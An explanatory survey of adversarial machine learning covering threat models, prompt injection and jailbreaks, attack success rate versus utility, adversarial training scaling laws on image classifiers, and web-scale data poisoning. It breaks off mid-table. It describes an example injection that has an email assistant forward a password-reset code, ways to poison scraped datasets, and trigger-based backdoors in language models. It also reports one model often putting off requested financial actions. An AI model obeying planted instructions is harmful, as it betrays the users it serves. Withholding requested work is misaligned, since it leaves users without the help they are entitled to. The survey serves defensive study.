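# Hardening AI models against attack with large datasets: training, testing and measuring robustness

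## What is attacked, who attacks it and what robustness means

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, and an attacker can exploit this to make a model misbehave. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. Researchers in the field first worked mainly on spam filters and image classifiers, and many now study large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps doing what its developer intended while someone tries to make it do otherwise.

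Nobody has proved that the learning algorithms in wide use are secure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, describes most defences as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work. Much of this work now involves large datasets. Developers screen the training text, gather or generate thousands of attacks, train the model on them, and then attack the trained model to estimate how often it will fail.

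### Inputs, training data and weights

An attacker can attack a model through its inputs, its training data, or its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.

Attacks on inputs are the most studied. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a picture of a stop sign that a classifier labels as a speed limit sign. Two more kinds of input attack arose with language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task.

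Data poisoning happens earlier. The attacker plants examples in the training data to make the trained model misbehave. This is plausible because developers scrape training text from many sites they do not control. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. They also record real attacks, including campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter.

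An attacker who holds the weights can continue training the model. This harmful fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, and anyone can do it when a developer publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this attacker is strictly stronger than one who only writes inputs, since they can also write inputs. Fine-tuning made no sense as a threat to image classifiers, because the attacker would only be training a worse classifier. But a language model contains knowledge that the attacker wants to extract, and they need not care if the model becomes worse at everything else.

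### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both arrive as text in the model's input, and some of the same tricks work for both. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by who controls the input. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, so the model can refuse. In a prompt injection, the user has made a legitimate request, but an attacker has planted text in material the model has to read to carry it out. Refusing would let the user down, so the model should ignore the planted text and finish the task.

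Usage of the term "prompt injection" is not quite consistent. Vassilev and colleagues call the third-party attack "indirect" prompt injection and some attacks by users "direct" prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google DeepMind, uses the term only for attacks by third parties. The narrower usage is more helpful because it matches a difference in what the model ought to do.

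Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, with no formal mark to show which it should obey and which it should only read. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form.

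### The threat model

A claim that a model is robust means little without a description of the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could flip bits in the model's memory. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds the number of queries and the amount of computing power and time available to the attacker.

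Take an email assistant. The user asks it to summarise the day's messages and enter any meetings in the calendar. It can read the inbox, write to the calendar and send mail. One of the messages comes from a stranger and contains a planted instruction. A threat model for this case might read:

- The attacker wants the assistant to forward a password-reset code from the inbox to an outside address.
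- They can reach only the text of the messages they send. The user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the weights are beyond them.
- They know which model the assistant runs on and how its defences work, but not what else is in the inbox.
- They can spend 50 messages, and they learn after each one whether the code arrived.

Each line changes the result. For the one about knowledge, Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Researchers call an attacker with full knowledge, including the weights, "white-box", one who can only send queries "black-box", and anything in between "grey-box".

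How often an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's goal. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo*, which became the standard test of prompt injection, that attacks rarely succeeded if the goal was conspicuously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. A model may refuse such an act because it looks dangerous, even after accepting the planted instruction as genuine. Kurakin and colleagues therefore give their attacker harmless goals, random actions unrelated to the user's request, to measure whether the model follows planted text at all. An assistant could do well on one test and badly on the other. More generally, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, treats success rates as incomparable across different threat models or objectives.

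### Attack success rate and utility

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), which has two forms that people often confuse. One is the share of attempts that succeed. The other is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once, where a scenario is a fixed combination of user task, attacker goal and place where the attacker can write.

Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts on the email assistant in each of 100 scenarios, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The ASR per attempt is 2%. If one attempt succeeds in each scenario, the ASR per scenario is 100%, and an attacker who keeps trying can succeed in all of them. If all 100 successes come from two scenarios, the ASR per scenario is 2%. The ASR per attempt is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how many scenarios are vulnerable to repeated attempts.

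Debenedetti and colleagues count results by scenario. They combine 97 user tasks with attacker goals to get 629 test cases, and when they try a collection of attacks, they count a case as broken if any attack works. Kurakin and colleagues also count by scenario, after a long search for an attack on each.

ASR needs a companion, utility, which is how well the model does its ordinary work. Benign utility is the share of user tasks completed when nobody attacks, and utility under attack is the share completed with the planted text present. (Debenedetti and colleagues give credit under attack only if the attacker's text also had no side effects; He and colleagues score the user's task separately from the attacker's.)

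The email assistant shows why both are necessary. A version that stops whenever a message looks suspicious might stop on all 100 of 100 attacked inboxes and never send out the code. Its ASR would be zero, the same as if it were switched off. Its utility under attack would also be zero, because it would write no summaries and add no meetings to the calendar. It would do little better on clean inboxes, because ordinary mail is full of instructions, such as requests from colleagues for files and from shops for confirmation.

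Real defences show milder forms of this. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity work, reports a trial of several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks. A fixed pattern-matching rule stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, against 42 with no guard. Another guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4, but also cut clean tasks completed from 23 to 13 out of 32. This trade-off is not inevitable, since a third guard let through 2 attacks and the agent still completed 22 clean tasks. The trial used only two fixed attacks, so it is weak evidence of how the guards would perform against an attacker who writes a new one.

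The same thing can happen with no guard in place. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions. The experimenters read its runs and found that it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. They then told it to act without asking for clarification, so that they would not count inaction as resistance.

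A model can also have a low attack success rate (ASR) because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models were easier to attack, possibly because the weaker ones tried to follow the injected instructions but failed. Those models are long out of date, but comparing a small model with a large one on ASR alone can still mislead.

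Injections are easier to score than jailbreaks. A short program can check whether the code left the mailbox, but deciding whether an answer to a jailbreak is harmful takes a judge, usually another language model. Rando and colleagues note that many judges have counted any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer was harmless.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the target. Kurakin and colleagues report that by mid-2025 static injections no longer worked on the leading models, while adaptive ones did. "Adaptive" has two meanings, and He and colleagues trace the confusion to two research communities.

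Machine-learning researchers have mostly used "adaptive attack" to mean an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues use it this way, and regard a test against attackers unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. Security researchers tend to mean an attack in which the attacker tries something, watches what happens and revises. The terms used by He and colleagues are "defense-adaptive" for the first sense and "iterative-adaptive" for the second.

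A stranger who has studied the email assistant's filter and writes a single message to get past it is adaptive only in the first sense. A stranger who knows nothing about the filter but rewrites the message each time the code fails to arrive is adaptive only in the second. The attacker in the threat model above is adaptive in both senses. Developers who report robustness to "adaptive attacks" should say which kind they tested and how many tries the attacker had.

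### The objective of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it behaves correctly on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a formula with a maximum inside a minimum. The inner part belongs to the attacker:

$$W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

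Here $x$ is an input, say a photograph of a horse, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, which they must pick from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes that the threat model allows. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the answer of a model with weights $\theta$ gets further from $y$. So $W$, the inner maximum, is the worst that an attacker can do to this one photograph. The outer part belongs to the developer:

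$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of that worst case over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution from which the photographs come. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that make this average as small as possible. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it, usually by projected gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that increases the loss without leaving $\mathcal{S}$.

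The formula is appealing because it comes with a guarantee. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed change will fool the model, even if it comes from an attack nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, so its value depends heavily on being able to define $\mathcal{S}$.

### From pixel limits to attack sets

A common rule for attacks on images, used in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), is that no pixel value may change by more than 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A change that small should leave a horse looking like a horse, so the old label still applies. Anyone can check whether an attack obeys the rule, and laboratories that use it can compare results.

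The rule is only a stand-in for human perception. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) observes that many papers simply assume an attacker has to be stealthy. Changes that the rule allows can also alter what people see. In a small study with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their original label. Carlini and colleagues defend the rule as a necessary test, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model will withstand those attackers.

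Text has no equally good measure of how far an input has moved from the original. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning, so the number of altered characters is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Rando and colleagues identify a deeper difference. In image classification, the right answer depends on the input, and replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, so the attacker has to stay near the original image. But a language model should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the input, so an attacker trying to elicit them has no original to stay near. The email attacker also writes a message from scratch, so $\mathcal{S}$ is every message that anyone could send.

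The rest of the formula is also hard to apply to text. There is no single correct summary of an inbox to serve as $y$, and text comes in discrete units, so the gradient methods that find the worst image work poorly on sentences. In 2025 Rando and colleagues wrote that people were better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs, but that has begun to change. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks people wrote for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models (Google's figure for its own models) and on some Claude models, while their swarm of cooperating AI agents still finds injections that work. Even with better search, $\mathcal{S}$ remains undefined.

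Developers can't write down every allowed change, so they use an attack set, which is a stored collection of attacks. In the formula, the attacks in the set replace the maximum over all allowed changes, and the model trains to behave correctly on them. Developers want large sets because a few hundred examples poorly represent every possible message. Writing injections by hand is slow, as He and colleagues note, so companies and academics now use automated attackers to produce them.

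This substitution removes the guarantee. Low loss on the collection shows that the model resists those attacks, but its resistance to others depends on how similar they are to the ones in the collection. Rando and colleagues would prefer that researchers seeking scientific understanding work on narrower, formally defined problems. They also give the counterargument that researchers could have invented artificial limits for text, such as a fixed-length prefix, but mostly chose to study realistic attackers. That choice seems right for someone who has to ship an email assistant, because the stranger attacking it won't respect such limits. However, the claim that the assistant is robust is then statistical, and only as good as the sample of attacks behind it.

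## How robustness grows with data, model size and compute in image classifiers

Researchers have measured the effect of data on robustness most carefully in image classifiers, where they agree on which changes an attacker may make. Most of the measurements use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, frog and ship, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly despite an attack. The attacker follows the 8/255 rule unless another limit is given.

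### Why robust learning needs more examples

Early adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made networks robust on their training images but much less so on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network until it classified its training images correctly even under attack. On new images it was right about 87% of the time without an attack, but only 47% with one. They suspected that 50,000 training images were too few, and they proved that in a simple setting a shortage of examples must cause this loss of robustness on new images.

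In their setting, an example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The centres of the classes are at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, and each example is the centre of its class plus random noise:

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The centre has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level, when $d$ is large, a single coordinate gives almost no information about the class, but all the coordinates together identify it reliably.

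One labelled example is then enough for ordinary learning. The learner multiplies the example by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, to get a vector $w$. It assigns a new input to class $+1$ if the inner product of the input with $w$ is positive, and to class $-1$ otherwise. With high probability, this classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

Now let an attacker shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. The inner product for a typical input is about $d$ in size, and the attacker can reduce it by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$. With one example, those entries are mostly noise of size $d^{1/4}$, so the reduction is about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$. This exceeds $d$ once $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $d^{-1/4}$, which is a tiny shift when $d$ is large. If the learner averages $n$ examples instead, the noise in $w$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$, and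 so does the damage. Keeping the damage below $d$ requires

$$n\gtrsim\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples, up to a constant factor, is enough. They also prove that no algorithm can learn robustly from many fewer, since below about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples every algorithm has a robust error close to one half, the same as guessing. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning needs about twice as many examples when the inputs have four times as many coordinates, while ordinary learning still needs one.

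But the gap depends on the data. In a second setting, every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier can undo any small shift by rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values. One example is then enough for robust learning too. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why researchers had already reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

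Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a case with a far larger gap. All coordinates but one are random, and the label depends on them through an arbitrary rule. The last coordinate also encodes the label, but its value is tiny. An ordinary learner can use that coordinate, but a robust learner can't rely on it because a small attack can erase it. The robust learner has to learn the arbitrary rule instead, which takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$.

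They then looked for something similar in CIFAR-10, using principal components, which order the directions in a dataset by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 account for only about 2% of the variation, a signal faint enough for an attacker to overwrite, yet an ordinary network given only these directions labelled about 85% of test images correctly. An ordinary network given only the first 16 directions, which account for 72% of the variation, reached only about 43%. A robust classifier therefore cannot use much of what makes ordinary classifiers accurate on these photographs, and has to learn from features that generalise less readily.

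### Where the extra images came from

The first large supply of extra training data was unlabelled photographs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, robust self-training. A developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and then runs adversarial training on all the images. The ordinary classifier doesn't need to be robust, because nobody has attacked the images it labels.

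In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 images from a large collection of web pictures to adversarial training, and their model beat the best robust models of the time. The extra images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training. A model trained on the same images without it labelled 96.4% of clean test images correctly and essentially none under attack.

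Later researchers trained classifiers on generated images. Gowal and colleagues did so in 2021, and in 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues used 50 million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps. The table shows how the robustness record changed as the number of training images grew.

| Work | Extra training images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
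| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 44% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 found on the web | 59.5% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 73.7% |

Models and training methods also changed over these years, so data doesn't deserve all the credit.

The scores are comparable because they all come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are refined versions of projected gradient descent, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on submitted models. A defence can resist these four attacks but fail against others, so RobustBench also lists a best known accuracy, which includes results from attacks designed for the particular model. It ranks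 models by the lower of the two figures.

### Projected gradient descent and its cost

Adversarial training needs an attack on every training image, and the usual choice is projected gradient descent. In the notation of the min-max objective, one step is

$$\delta_t=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{t-1},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the attack runs as follows:

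1. Start with a random change $\delta_0$ that stays within 8/255 for every pixel value.
2. Run the model on the altered image and work out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. This is the sign of the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha=2/255$ in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
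5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.

Suppose the red value of one pixel starts 5/255 above the original and raising it increases the loss. After one round it is 7/255 above. The next round would take it to 9/255, so the projection cuts it back to 8/255. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the image mean that lowering it now increases the loss, in which case eight more rounds can take it to the opposite limit, 8/255 below the original.

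Each round requires running the model again. Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, each of which computes the model's output for one image.

| Work for one training image | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack rounds, each a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels | 20 |
| The model's answer on the clean image, which the attack uses for comparison | 1 |
| The model's answers on the clean and attacked images, for the training loss | 2 |
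| A backward pass through both images to update the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Ordinary training takes about 3 units of compute, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, so this form of adversarial training takes nine times as much. The loss in the table is TRADES, which penalises a model both for wrong predictions on clean images and for predictions that change under attack. Developers can't reduce the compute by generating the attacks once and reusing them, because every update changes the weights, and the worst attack on the old weights may be harmless to the new ones.

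### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs to find out whether a developer should spend on a larger model, more images or better images. They trained eight sizes of one standard network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (weights), on datasets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality by using seven sources of images, with Fréchet Inception Distances (FIDs) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Each model saw nearly all of its images only once.

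They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With their constants filled in, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ their FID. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality, and no amount of scale reduces it. To turn the loss into robust accuracy they fitted a straight line, $1.2575-0.7496\,L$.

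Their best model had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With $F=1.65$, the formula gives a loss of about 0.70 and a robust accuracy of about 74%. The actual AutoAttack score was 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. That is a good sign for the formula, since the run used five times as many images as any of those behind the fit. (The line converts to accuracy under a slightly weaker attack, which usually gives about a point more than AutoAttack, so the match is a little less exact than it looks.)

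Further gains take far more compute. The formula predicts about 78% with ten times the parameters and ten times the images, which requires a hundred times the compute. Another hundredfold increase in compute raises the prediction to about 80%. The predicted limit, for an infinitely large model trained on infinitely many images of this quality, is about 84%.

Image quality sets that limit. For one tested source, with an FID of 14.26, the same arithmetic gives a limit of about 70%. So a model trained on unlimited images of this poorer quality would still be less robust than one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on a finite number of good ones. The 70% figure is rough, because they fitted the line from loss to accuracy using only their best images. The formula also fitted the worst images badly, and they needed a more complicated one to cover all seven sources.

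### Dividing compute between model and data

The same experiments suggest how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues selected the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute $C$ and fitted power laws to the model size and amount of data in those runs, $N^*\propto C^a$ and $D^*\propto C^b$. They also derived $a$ and $b$ from the loss formula.

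| Basis of the estimate | $a$ | $b$ | Parameters, for 10 times the compute | Images, for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best runs, good images (FID 1.76) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 3.6 times | 2.7 times |
| Best runs, poor images (FID 35.54) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Loss formula, good images (FID 1.76) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 3.0 times | 3.3 times |

The multipliers are powers of ten, for instance $10^{0.56}\approx3.6$. Suppose a developer has a well-balanced model of 100 million parameters, trained on 100 million images, and then gets ten times the compute. With good images, the first row suggests about 360 million parameters and 270 million images. With poor images it would be about 540 million parameters and 190 million images, because adding poor images improves the model less and the compute helps more in a larger network.

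The first and third rows use the same images but differ on whether the model or the dataset should grow faster. I would not conclude much from the difference between 0.56 and 0.48. It is safer to conclude only that, with good data, the model and dataset should grow at similar rates.

All of Bartoldson and colleagues' fits imply that the 2023 record model by Zekai Wang and colleagues was too large for its data. Bartoldson's team confirmed this by using the same compute to train a smaller model on more images. That model had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and scored 71.59%, about a point higher than the larger model.

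A developer may want an even smaller model, since it takes less compute to run. According to the loss formula, halving the size of the best-balanced model and adding enough images to compensate increases training compute by only about 10%.

### The plateau and the invalid images

With perfect images ($F=0$) and unlimited scale, the loss formula gives a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting near that accuracy would take roughly $10^{30}$ floating-point operations, hundreds of millions of times the compute of the best run. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

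An extrapolation that far may be unreliable. The more complicated formula puts the plateau at 0.52, or about 87%, so its height depends on the choice of curve. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore examined the images themselves for a separate reason why accuracy might stop short of 100%.

AutoAttack fooled the team's best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members tried to label the attacked versions, as did GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model. Assuming the three people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, they averaged 90.46% accuracy on the whole set, very close to the predicted plateau.

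An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four viewers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most viewers gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had in effect changed the picture to show a different animal. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

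The often-repeated figure of 10% is probably a little high, because the viewers mislabelled some of the same photographs before any attack, which accounts for three or four of the ten percentage points. The 727 invalid images make up about 7% of the test set. Three colleagues are a small sample. The attacks also targeted the model, so the human score doesn't show how well people would handle attacks aimed at them.

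Still, the main finding seems sound, and it affects training as well as testing. The team found an image of a horse that looked partly like a dog after the ten-round training attack. A model that trains on such an image learns to call something dog-like a horse. Part of the remaining error on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the rule for how much an attack may change the pixels, and more data can't remove that part.

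### Whether more data keeps helping

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack rounds, and found that the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%.

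Differences in training data help reconcile the two studies. Debenedetti and colleagues added at most a million generated images, so they used much of their extra compute for more passes over the same data, more attack rounds or larger networks. Their runs with generated images improved clearly faster with compute than those without. Bartoldson and colleagues trained every model on at least 5 million images and used more images for larger models.

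Results can also be hard to reproduce. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% when they rebuilt a training set-up from Gowal and colleagues, for which they cite a published score of 63.58%. Their best model reached 60.14%. The 3.66-point gap between the rebuilt and published versions is larger than the gain that set the 2024 record, so small differences between papers may reflect details of the training code.

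Prach and Lampert separated the effect of data from that of compute. They trained on fractions of CIFAR-10 and increased the number of passes in proportion, so a model with half the images trained on each one twice as often. Every doubling of the dataset added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Training longer on a fixed dataset gave smaller gains that flattened out.

Certified accuracy counts only images for which a proof shows that no allowed change can cause a misclassification, and it requires networks whose output can't change by more than their input does. The limit on changes was also different, at a total of 36/255 across the whole image. The 5 points therefore can't be compared with AutoAttack scores. Accuracy starts near chance, rises steadily with each doubling, and flattens towards the top of the curve. The loss formula predicts a similar slowdown on its own scale, with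 less than a point gained from doubling the best run's 500 million images.

The trend continued when Prach and Lampert added generated images to the original 50,000, but the gains shrank unless they also enlarged the model. They tentatively explain the steady rise by the distance from a test image to the nearest training image, which falls roughly with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Accuracy should rise as this distance falls if a classifier does better on images that resemble something in its training set. By their estimate, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training image would need at least $10^{31}$ images to become robust.

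More data helps much less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times the data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and ten times the model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far larger, less selective datasets. The attacks were mild, such as random noise, masks and changes of style, and none used the model's gradients. The control run by Carmon and colleagues showed that a model trained on plenty of data can still fail completely against an attack that uses gradients.

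### Adversarial training on web-scale image sets

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so it wasn't clear whether the same approach would take too much compute on full-sized photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. They called the method AdvXL and tested it on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

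They reduced the compute needed by making most of the training crude. The model first trains for a long time on shrunken images with one attack round, then briefly on full-sized images with three. In trials on a smaller model, shrinking the images to 112 pixels cut the compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Using two or three attack rounds instead of one in the first stage made almost no difference. Without the short second stage, robust accuracy fell from 52.5% to 39.3%.

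Web images also come with captions instead of class labels. To train on these captions, Wang and colleagues used the text network from CLIP, a pair of networks that match images with descriptions. The attacker alters each image so that it matches its caption less well, and the model learns to match the two despite the change.

The largest model reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. Wang and colleagues also tested it against attacks it hadn't trained on, which limited the total change to the image. It scored 70.4% and 46.7% under two different measures of that change, about 14 and 13 points above earlier models. Since the model, dataset and training schedule all grew together, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the data.

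Generated images have been less useful on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts brought only limited improvements. In their own larger runs, the loss began to oscillate and the models then overfitted to the attacks used in training, so the researchers had to change the training procedure as well as the amount of data.

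Robust image networks can also process images for a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several in that role. In one test, the score of a system with an ordinary CLIP image network fell from about 75 to 28 points under an attack limited to 4/255. With a network from the AdvXL family, it fell from about 72 to 58. The attacks in this comparison alter pixels, so the results don't show how well these systems resist planted text.

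### The records since 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 record from 71.07% to 73.71%, and their model was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. The runner-up, MeanSparse, modifies the same model to dampen small variations in its internal signals. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack designed for the modification lowers its score to 73.10%.

On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the RobustBench record is even older. The 2023 model by Zekai Wang and colleagues leads with 42.66%, and MeanSparse again falls below the original model, from 44.78% to 42.25%, under an attack adapted to it. By the scaling law, the next four percentage points on CIFAR-10 would take about a hundred times the compute of the current record, which is one possible explanation for the standstill there.

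## Screening the pretraining data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the open web. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot or an agent through post-training, which uses less data, chosen more carefully. They have two reasons to screen the pretraining text: attackers may have planted examples in it, and some of it contains information the developers don't want the model to learn.

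### Getting text into a web-scraped corpus

Researchers studying data poisoning used to assume that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined this assumption and identified two ways an outsider could do so.

One way to poison pretraining data is to buy lapsed domains from a dataset's list of web addresses. This works because users of the list download the pages later than the curators saw them, so a domain's new owner can change the content in between. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. Another way is to edit a site that anyone can change, such as Wikipedia. Moderators often undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently.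 By a cautious estimate, an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot.

The team replaced 1,000 images, only 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of one dataset. The model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison datasets, and found none.

A list of web addresses is safer if it comes with a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted hashes. But a hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized picture. In one set of about 400 million images, 175 million had changed within five months, and they saw nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they sampled. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking the snapshot of its articles in random order, or holding back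 new edits until moderators have had time to check them.

These measures protect particular lists and sites, but most pretraining text comes from general crawls of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern corpus. The paper studies attackers who place text on pages they don't own. Such text still has to get past the developer's quality filters before a model trains on it.

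### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%, which is an implausible amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

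The documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the model was meant to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

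The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of a corpus of $D$ tokens is $420{,}000/D$, which shrinks as the corpus grows.

| Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
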